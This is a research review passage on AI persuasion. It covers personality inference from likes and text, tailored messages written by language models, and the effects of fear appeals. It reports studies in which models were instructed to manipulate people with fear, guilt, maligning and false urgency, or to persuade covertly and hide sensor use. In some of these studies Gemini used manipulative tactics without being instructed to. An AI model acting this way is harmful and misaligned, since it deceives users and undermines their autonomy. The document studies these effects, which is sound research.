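Simchon and colleagues report that a model using a few dozen likes judged people's personality traits more accurately than their friends or colleagues did, and with 300 likes it did better than their spouses. However, these comparisons cover all the traits together. In a 2013 study by Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, likes predicted neuroticism less well (a correlation of about 0.30) than openness (0.43) or extraversion (0.40).

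The targeting experiments mostly used extraversion and openness, which are easier to infer than neuroticism. Matz and colleagues chose these two traits partly because they are strongly associated with likes, and never tested neuroticism. Carrella and colleagues used openness because their language-based model predicted it especially well. These results may therefore overstate what a persuader could achieve with anxious people, who are harder to identify, even if a message written for them works equally well once it reaches them.

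Models can estimate personality from text with similar accuracy. Simchon and colleagues collected the comments of 1,105 Reddit users who belonged to fiction-writing forums and had completed a personality questionnaire. They trained a model on 80 percent of these users and tested it on the rest. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.33 with the questionnaire scores. A second model estimated personality from the stories people had chosen to comment on, and its correlation was only 0.13. Users with higher estimated neuroticism used words such as "I" and "me" more often, a pattern not found for any other trait. Researchers have also linked frequent use of these words to anxiety and depression.

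If the scores follow bell curves, a model with a correlation of 0.33 would place about 61 percent of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 percent by guessing. A model with a correlation of 0.13 would place 54 percent correctly. The invented figure of 60 percent in the earlier formula was therefore realistic for this kind of inference. A persuader can improve on it by contacting only people with extreme predicted scores. Among the tenth of people whom the first model rates as most neurotic, about 73 percent would actually be above average, but the persuader would have to skip the other nine-tenths or send them something else.

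Poor inference also makes the effects of targeting harder to detect. If matching works in proportion to a person's true trait, targeting based on an estimate that correlates at 0.33 with that trait produces only about a third of the effect, and an experiment needs about nine times as many people to detect it. This may be why the 2024 follow-up found an effect with questionnaires but not with an algorithm. A sample of 280 was probably too small to show whether the algorithm's effect was zero or just weak.

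Matz and colleagues used even less information, a single like per person, so they regard their estimates as conservative. But their results are surprisingly large for so little information. Fans of "Stargate" and fans of "Making People Laugh" differ in more than extraversion, so likes may have worked partly by revealing people's interests, which can affect what they buy whatever their personality.

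### Telling people that a message targets them

Theories of reactance and persuasion knowledge predict that targeting will lose some of its power if people notice it. Teaching people about their own personality can help them notice. In *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues gave people a short extraversion questionnaire and told them how they compared with others. They were then better at spotting advertisements aimed at people like them. But the researchers did not measure whether recognizing the targeting made the advertisements less persuasive.

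Carrella and colleagues tested that in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. They took real political advertisements that ran on Facebook in Britain between 2019 and 2021, removed the pictures and advertisers' names, and used a model to score how much the text would appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants came from the top and bottom 30 percent of openness scores. Each person rated five mismatched advertisements, five matched ones, and five matched ones with a pop-up warning that the text seemed to be tailored to them.

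Without a warning, people rated mismatched advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points lower than matched ones on a five-point scale of persuasiveness. That is a *d* of roughly 0.12 to 0.17, even though the researchers compared matched messages with mismatched ones and picked people with fairly extreme scores. The warning lowered the ratings of matched advertisements by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last drop was significant. The researchers concluded that warnings have no meaningful effect.

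That conclusion is too strong, because they counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero. The advantage of targeting was 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as having no effect. Averaging the three results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a reduction of about 0.04 points, roughly a quarter of the advantage. Warnings may therefore help a little, but most of the advantage remains.

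The researchers also told participants that they were using answers from earlier surveys on the same platform, which people tend to find more acceptable than secret profiling. Some participants may have taken the warning as a sign that an advertisement suited them. They might react differently if they learned from a pop-up that a company had inferred their fear of burglars and written to them because of it.

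## Experiments on personalization by language models

People wrote most of the messages in earlier targeting experiments, so researchers had only a few versions to match to each recipient. A language model can write a new message for each recipient and respond to their replies. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much more persuasive a model is when it has information about the recipient. Few of these tests used fear appeals, but their results are a guide to how much AI tailoring adds to a message, whatever emotion it uses.

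### Early tests with single messages

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than its non-personalized messages. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that political advertisements were more persuasive when tailored to personality. They warned that combining such writing with automatic personality inference could create a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input.

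Two other teams found little advantage in tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, restated their finding that tailoring political messages to people's demographic attributes did not make them more persuasive. Because they had tested one model and one way of instructing it, they said this might be a lower bound on what models could do. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial American issues, in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

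In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for one-line phone advertisements aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious), and showed one advertisement to each of 400 people. Open people who saw the advertisement written for them were more inclined to buy than other people who saw it (4.14 against 3.69 on a 5-point scale). Neurotic people were slightly less inclined to buy than others after seeing the advertisement for neurotic people (3.77 against 4.15), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Advertisements by human writers produced the same pattern.

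The researchers suggest that neurotic people avoid messages that touch on their anxieties. But they compared different people's reactions to the same advertisement, and neurotic people may be less enthusiastic about phones or advertisements in general. The tailored line could have worked better on them than a generic one, and this experiment would not have detected it.

### Debates with and without personal data

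Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalization in live debates. They randomly assigned 900 people to 12 conditions, which varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had personal data about the participant, and whether opinions on the topic tend to be weak, moderate or strong. According to Gizmodo, the data covered gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation.

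The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |

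The last row, which attracted the most attention, combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data. The original paper called that difference significant (*P* = 0.04), but an *Author Correction* in September 2026 changed the value to *P* = 0.07 to fix a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, with an interval from −3 to +128 percent.

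The formula used earlier to convert odds gives a *d* of about 0.22 for this result, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45, so personalization could have no effect or a larger effect than the average fear appeal (0.29).

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Salvi told PsyPost that the team found no sign of personalization in the style or structure of its arguments. If the data helped, it probably affected which arguments GPT-4 made. Human debaters given the same data were no more persuasive than those without it.

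### Personalization compared with information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study that measured personalization more precisely. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

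The researchers personalized the models in three ways. They gave a model the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, trained it on earlier conversations that included such information and nine demographic and political details, or used all this information to select the most promising reply. They also varied the models' instructions and training. The table compares how much these changes altered the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

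| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| The next-best instruction | 1.37 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Selecting replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| The same selection (leading companies' models) | 0.63 |
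| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

The interval for the gain from personalization runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. This result is more informative than the null results from small experiments, because it shows that the gain was real but small. The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points without personal data, so personalization increased that effect by about a twentieth.

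The most persuasive models made more checkable claims, a quality the researchers call information density. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The effect of personalization was about as large as the difference associated with one and a half more claims. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that companies had trained for release.

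The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so some of this association may have other causes. A model that has to argue from evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the topic. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

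Any gain from tailoring could come from the extra information in a tailored message rather than from its personal relevance. If a fire service tells householders that homes as old as theirs catch fire more often than new ones, it makes the danger more personal but also adds a fact. A generic letter of the same length with a different fact might work as well. To separate the two effects, experimenters have to give both groups the same number of claims, which most personalization studies have not done.

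The voting experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that models persuade through information. In the 2024 American and 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They ran a further experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted preferences by more than political advertising typically does, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. The models relied on relevant facts and evidence, some of them inaccurate, rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have been more guarded or more attentive than people in ordinary life.

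*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four chatbot experiments. Only the fourth included a group without personalized answers, and that group did not differ significantly from the group with them. The first three tailored the chatbot's answers to political preferences that participants had stated, and a post hoc analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. That ranking may have been misleading because people who give a chatbot more information to tailor its answers to may also be more open to persuasion.

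### AI and human writers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found little average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Across seven studies that compared them directly, with 17,422 participants, the difference was 0.02 in favor of AI, on a scale almost identical to *d*, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This suggests that if tailoring adds little, the general quality of AI's writing may not give it an advantage either.

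This estimate shows how much a persuader gains by replacing a human writer with a model, but mostly for messages that aren't tailored. Only one of the seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization. The search ended in May 2025 and the newest model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models could be more persuasive than the estimate suggests.

About three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies. When the researchers analyzed several features together, conversations did better than single messages. With only 12 results, though, an analysis with that many variables can easily find patterns that won't recur. The researchers also noted that human writers tended to produce more vivid and emotional messages, while models relied more on analysis. Models might therefore be less suited to writing fear appeals than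 policy arguments, unless the persuader instructs them to write differently.

### Donations and false tailoring

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested how AI writing and tailoring affect both donations and opinions. Participants saw six social media posts from American cancer charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to the participant and one tailored to somebody else. Most experiments leave out this last kind, false tailoring.

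The researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. For the false tailoring, they reversed the profile, so an older, right-leaning, religious man would see a post written for a young, left-leaning, nonreligious woman. In the first study, with 658 participants, 16 people with academic training in behavioral science wrote the human posts. In the second, with 642 participants, 164 members of the public wrote posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes.

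GPT-4.5's posts raised more money than human posts in both studies. Each received an average of 14.2 percent of the bonus in the first study, compared with 12.7 percent for human posts. In the second, the averages were 13.3 percent for GPT-4.5 and 10.5 percent for humans. GPT-4.5's advantage did not depend significantly on whether the posts were tailored.

The results for tailoring were less consistent. In the first study, true tailoring raised no more money than a generic post, while false tailoring raised less. In the second study, truly tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, generic ones 11.1 percent and falsely tailored ones 11.0 percent. The gain from true tailoring was a *d* of 0.12 (interval 0.03 to 0.21), which would raise a compliance rate of 20 percent to between 23 and 24 percent.

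Caffier and colleagues attribute that gain to human writers who knew their audience better. This can explain only part of the gain, because the AI posts were reused from the first study and their gain did not differ significantly from that of the human posts. Differences between the samples or chance could explain the rest. The stakes were also tiny, since the gain was about a quarter of a cent and the money came from the researchers.

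These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula for the average gain, *qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*. In the second study, a correct profile gained 2.6 points and a wrong one lost 0.1. A persuader who guessed right 60 percent of the time would gain about 1.5 points on average. In the first study, correct profiles produced no reliable gain to offset the losses from wrong ones, so the generic post would have been the better choice. Ordinary mistakes may do less harm than these figures suggest, since a system that gets someone's age wrong will often still have the other three details right.

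The model's false tailoring may have been easier to notice than the human writers'. In the second study, people rated the model's falsely tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (4.55 against 4.94 on a 7-point scale), but rated the human writers' falsely tailored and generic posts about equally. A model that follows its instructions closely may produce a more obvious mismatch when the profile is wrong.

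### Reading a person's state from sensors

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could adapt during a conversation by using bodily signals, which, unlike demographic details, change as a person reacts. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen, on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living.

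In two conversations, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. It was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants did not know about the sensing until halfway through the session.

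People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 percent) and in 12 of 46 without it (26 percent). With sensing, attitudes shifted an average of 0.57 points more on a 7-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Before participants learned about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot that used it 1.42 points more persuasive.

This is the most striking result in favor of personalization, but 24 people are too few to establish the size of the effect. The interval includes both a shift too small to matter and one that would be remarkably large for a six-to-eight-minute conversation. The study recruited participants through university channels, and each participant discussed different topics with and without sensing.

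The experiment also cannot show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. Heart rate and pupil size change for many reasons, and the researchers treat them as ambiguous. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions (68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without it) and the conversations were slightly shorter. People may have found a chatbot that made statements more convincing than one that kept questioning them. One test would be to give the model another person's signals. If it persuaded just as well, its success would not depend on knowing how the person it was talking to felt.

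After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 to 0.33 points. This is consistent with the persuasion knowledge model, but the researchers always told participants between the second and third conversations, so the drop could also be due to the order of the conversations, for example if people grew tired of arguing. The effect on attitudes did not differ significantly before and after disclosure, so it is unclear whether disclosure protects people or only makes them think less of the chatbot.

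### Memory and visible tailoring

Commercial chatbots can now remember earlier conversations, which gives them a more natural way to learn what troubles someone. In *Tailored to you*, another Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations. Another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's psychology, life events and habits. The third group's chatbot had no personal information.

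People clearly noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. After the first session, they were also less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot was not personalized (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may provoke reactance. That cannot fully explain the result, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also point out that only the two personalized versions had instructions on how to personalize, and that these instructions may have made the advice worse or the attempt at familiarity awkward.

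The difference shrank over the week, particularly for people whose chatbot had the profile. In the fitted trends, their shortfall roughly halved by the fifth day. Single-session experiments may therefore overestimate how much people resist personalization, although there was no sign in this experiment that the shortfall became an advantage within five days.

Memory may also affect persuasion less directly, by getting people to reveal more personal information that a persuader could use later. Personal disclosures rose in every group but faster with memory, even though people did not report having disclosed more. Over the five days, disclosures averaged 3.34 per conversation with memory and 3.04 without personalization, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. However, these chatbots were meant to advise people, and after a pilot study the researchers had changed the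 chatbots' instructions to stop them from amplifying users' emotions.

Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring that was even more visible. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city at risk of flooding, where experts recommended setting aside money for problems with a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In the tailored version, it said it would explain this in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and used matching analogies. Some people talked to a neutral assistant and others to a warm one that used praise and emojis.

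The neutral assistant without tailoring was the most persuasive. Tailoring reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by 7 points on a 100-point scale. When the assistant was warm, tailoring no longer made it less persuasive, but the warm, tailored assistant did no better than the neutral, untailored one. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed decisions. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

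The analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget, so they may have diluted the argument. Once the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the harm from tailoring was no longer significant. The announcement itself may also have put people off. A chatbot that chose a suitable argument without saying so would avoid both problems, but a persuader who wants to show understanding of someone's worries has to mention them.

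### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment by White and colleagues in which people donated more after a personalized conversation with a chatbot than after a non-personalized one about an unrelated topic, so the difference includes the effect of discussing donations at all. In another experiment, by Thomas Costello and his colleagues, conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. Yazan and colleagues point out that all the persuasive conversations were personalized, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of personalization. Estimates of that effect tend to be smaller when the comparison is a strong non-personalized argument on the same topic.

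People's ratings of a message are also a poor measure of its effect on them. In the second donation study, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94), although tailored posts raised more money overall. Conversely, one participant in the headset experiment, who had started with a very strong opinion, considered the chatbot's points quite valid but did not change position. Studies that rely on ratings, as some early ones did, may therefore miss a gain or report one that would not change anyone's behavior.

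A model without personal data can still tailor its arguments during a conversation. If a user says in the second turn that their main worry is cost, the model can address cost. The experiments by Salvi and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured what *advance* information adds to a conversation that may already be partly tailored. A single generic message cannot adapt, so personal data has more room to improve it. Some of the advantage of conversations over 200-word messages may come from adaptation, but conversations also have room for more claims, and the experiments did not separate the two effects.

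The last explanation is that researchers gave the models the wrong information. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the 2024 ChatGPT studies, argue that tailoring to demographics should not help if people care little about those attributes, and that deeper characteristics such as moral values would work better. More detail has not reliably helped so far. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own explanations of their opinions, and the DeepMind team's profiles covered far more than demographics. But a person's explanation of their views on housing policy does not describe what worries them most.

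None of these experiments used a model to infer a specific fear from each person's earlier chats, then compared the behavior of people warned about that danger with the behavior of people warned about a different one. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) studies a related task, predicting from a person's history how persuasive they will find a message.

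## Experiments in which a language model uses fear

The experiments on personalization mostly left fear out. In a few others, researchers had a model frighten people or stir other emotions, without tailoring the message to each person's worries. The largest of these is a Google DeepMind study of manipulation, which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues published in March 2026.

### The DeepMind experiments

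The team ran nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. The studies had 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. In the policy studies, each person considered a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with less risk of side effects.

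The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions of about equal size. In the first, they told the model to promote one option and use manipulative tactics. In the second, they gave it the same kind of goal but did not mention manipulation. In the third, participants had no contact with AI and read cards that favored one option.

Participants rated the options before and after. The team counted a belief as reversed if the rating crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favored, and as strengthened if a rating that was neutral or already on that side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the extreme. Participants could then sign a petition or ask to talk to an adviser, and could give up some of their bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The charities and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they were spending real money.

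The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the numbers that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief reversed | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief reversed | 35 | 62 | 65 |
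| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief reversed | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The model clearly did better than the cards in finance and policy. This advantage could come from the conversation format rather than from manipulation, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a model persuades better in conversation than with a fixed message.

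Comparing the two AI conditions isolates the effect of telling the model to manipulate. The instruction made a significant difference to three of the six belief outcomes, one in finance and two in health, and to none of the six actions. The manipulative model did better on all six actions, by an average of 1 percentage point. The 95 percent interval for that average is about −0.4 to 2.4 points, or a little wider because each person contributed two actions. The instruction may therefore have had a small effect on behavior or none, but a large average effect is unlikely.

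### How often the model used fear

The researchers counted eight tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most frequent in both conditions, so the model sometimes used fear to persuade people even when it had not been asked to manipulate them.

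Akbulut and colleagues counted an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated a real danger or invented one. Their results are therefore about scaremongering, and the conversations "without fear" may contain many honest warnings.

A second language model did the counting. It agreed with experts 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy fell to 57 percent on a set of harder cases, measured against the judgment of two people. Experts agreed with the model somewhat more than with laypeople, but agreement was low in both cases. The counts are reliable enough to show that the instruction greatly increased manipulation, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular sentence was scaremongering or a fair warning.

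*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, gives as its example of harmful manipulation a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad decision about their health. Yet Gemini had less influence on health than on any other subject. This does not show that fear fails in health conversations, because the team did not count tactics there. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards may have kept it close to the information it was given, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

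### Why fear went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without a given tactic. After they corrected a data-filtering error, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior. Maligning other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change in belief.

One explanation is that fear put people off. The theories of reactance and persuasion knowledge both predict this when people recognize an exaggerated danger as a tactic. The topics were also poorly suited to fear appeals. A warning that a high-speed railway will overrun its budget barely threatens the reader, and signing a petition is a very indirect way to avoid the harm. In Witte's model, people who see no threat to themselves ignore the message, so at best such a warning would take up a turn that the language model could have used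 for a better argument.

But the model may also have used fear because people were already resisting its arguments. The researchers did not randomly assign which conversations would contain fear. The model generated its messages in response to what people wrote, and someone who rejects two reasonable arguments may prompt a more alarming third one. Resistance would then lead to fear appeals, and the two would be correlated even if fear helped to persuade people.

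An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose 100 people are resistant and 100 are receptive, and fear raises everyone's chance of being persuaded by 5 percentage points. The model uses fear on 60 of the resistant people but only 20 of the receptive ones.

| Group | Persuaded with fear | Persuaded without fear |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 9 of 60 (15%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
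| Receptive | 13 of 20 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Everyone | 22 of 80 (28%) | 52 of 120 (43%) |

Fear increases persuasion in both groups, but when the groups are combined, it seems to reduce persuasion by almost 16 points. The correlation between fear and persuasion is about −0.16.

Akbulut and colleagues removed part of this problem by analyzing belief reversal only among people who initially held the opposing view. However, some of them held that view more firmly than others, and the model could have detected this from their replies. The topic could also produce a false association between fear and weaker persuasion. If alarming arguments are easy to make against facial recognition and people's views on it are hard to change, conversations about it would contain more fear appeals and persuade fewer people.

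The positive results for maligning have the same weakness. A user who complains about politicians invites the model to join in, and may already be inclined to agree with it.

Chance is a smaller concern, but the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Eight tactics and four outcomes could give up to 32 correlations, and one or two of those would look significant even if no tactic had any effect. The researchers tested fewer than 32 because they left out tactics with too few examples. Errors by the model that did the counting would usually make a real association look weaker rather than create a false one.

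The instruction was randomly assigned, which gives better evidence about cause. The instruction more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative tactic, and petition signing rose by 1.6 points (interval −2.4 to 5.5). If these tactics strongly repelled people, signing should have fallen. But the instruction increased several tactics together, so fear could have reduced signing while maligning increased it, canceling the effect.

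In the older experiments on fear messages, researchers did assign fear at random, and they found that it helped on average. This is also evidence against the idea that fear generally repels people. But those messages mostly gave health advice, and an exaggerated argument about a railway could have the opposite effect.

The DeepMind team's transcripts could help show whether fear repelled people or the model used it more on people who were already resistant. If people usually objected before the model's first appeal to fear, their resistance would explain at least part of the correlation. If the model used fear just as often on people who had not objected, the evidence that fear repels people would be stronger. The team also generated conversations between Gemini and a second model that played a participant and was instructed to be either resistant or easy to convince. Comparing how often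 Gemini used fear on the two kinds of participant would directly test whether resistance makes Gemini use fear more often.

How often the model manipulates may depend on whom it is talking to. In those simulated conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5 percent of responses with the instruction and 22.3 percent without it, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently. The researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved, which may explain some of the increase.

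### Emotional strategies assigned at random

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by telling a model which strategy to use and assigning the strategies at random. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, the second of which used this method. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to get participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

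The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These gains are larger than the 5 to 7 points in the DeepMind policy studies, but the comparison favors the models here, because the DeepMind control group read arguments for one side and this one read none.

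The second experiment compared eight strategies, including emotional activation and anticipated regret (getting people to imagine how they would feel later if they did not act). All eight increased signing.

| Strategy | Added signatures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions (planning when and how to act) | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation (starting with smaller requests) | 20.6 |
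| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

The four remaining strategies, including both emotional ones, ranged from 16.2 to 20.6 points and averaged about 19 if the groups were equally large. The emotional strategies therefore worked, but no better than helping people plan what to do. This fits the evidence from older fear appeals that persuaders gain at least as much by focusing on the recommended action as by focusing on the danger.

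Emotional activation can involve emotions other than fear, such as the compassion that a petition against child poverty might call for. Anticipated regret is closer to a fear appeal because it describes a bad outcome that the person can avoid by acting, but that outcome is a feeling rather than a danger. The experiment therefore puts a likely upper limit on the advantage of emotional strategies over other strategies, but it doesn't provide a figure for fear.

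Information was among the best strategies for changing people's attitudes to the petition but the worst for getting them to sign it. This complicates the explanation from earlier experiments that models persuade mainly by supplying facts. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.18. With so few strategies, the interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the two could still be closely related. But the first experiment, with 15 combinations of model and conversation type, found a correlation of 0.05.

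Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it. If fear appeals follow the same pattern, an AI system might get compliance most easily from people who already agree with the advice but have not yet followed it. For example, someone who has meant for months to buy a smoke alarm may need only a reason to do it today.

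The experiment cannot show whether this extends to actions that demand more than signing a petition, which takes a minute. The researchers doubt whether the results would carry over to decisions such as getting vaccinated. They also paid people to take part in the conversation, whereas a persuader in ordinary life would have to find another way to start one.

### Letters from a future child

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to combining a frightening subject with tailoring. The researchers randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or one from their own child in 2050. For the last version, parents supplied the child's name, age, gender and location, and chose a picture of the child as an adult. All three versions described a future with limited climate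 action and one with strong action.

The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their donations or their support for climate policies. Parents could donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was 3 percentage points higher with the stranger's letter than with the report (interval −2 to 9), and 4 points higher with the child's letter (interval −2 to 10). Support for a package of climate policies hardly changed.

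The gain from making the letter personal was therefore about 1 point, with an interval of roughly −5 to 7. That interval includes the 3 or 4 points that tailoring would add if it worked as well as in the better of the two charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, but it makes a dramatic gain unlikely, at least for this kind of letter.

Many parents also did not finish reading. The main analysis covered the 1,654 who opened both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks: 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started out equally large, about 82 percent of parents opened both parts of the report, but only about 59 percent opened both of their child's letters. Some may have been avoiding an upsetting message, or the letters may have taken longer to read. Either way, the groups analyzed were no longer fully random. If the parents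 who opened both letters cared more about the climate, the letters would look more effective than they were.

The letters may also have weakened the case for acting. Parents who read them thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. Someone who doubts the good outcome is achievable has less reason to believe that a policy or a donation will bring it about, so the letters may have lowered what Witte calls response efficacy while making the danger more vivid. The analysis was exploratory, so this is only a possible explanation for the weak results.

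This experiment did not isolate fear either, since every letter described a hopeful future as well as a bleak one. The personal details identified the people the parent loves but not the parent's fears, so a parent who worries most about wildfire and one who worries most about the cost of heating would have received letters built from the same kinds of facts.

None of these experiments varied both fear and individual tailoring. The DeepMind team varied manipulation but did not tailor it to participants' measured anxieties, and suggests studying highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people in future work. Caffier and colleagues varied tailoring but not fear. We can't just add the two effects, because the theories disagree about how they combine.

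### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

King cautions that behavior in the DeepMind studies may not predict real-world behavior. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that the two can differ greatly. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could without arousing suspicion.

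The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers had some participants who had used an ordinary chatbot hold a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If people's inclination to act shifted as much as their attitudes, the covert campaign would raise a compliance rate of 20 percent to 21 percent, and the open conversation would raise it to about 32 percent.

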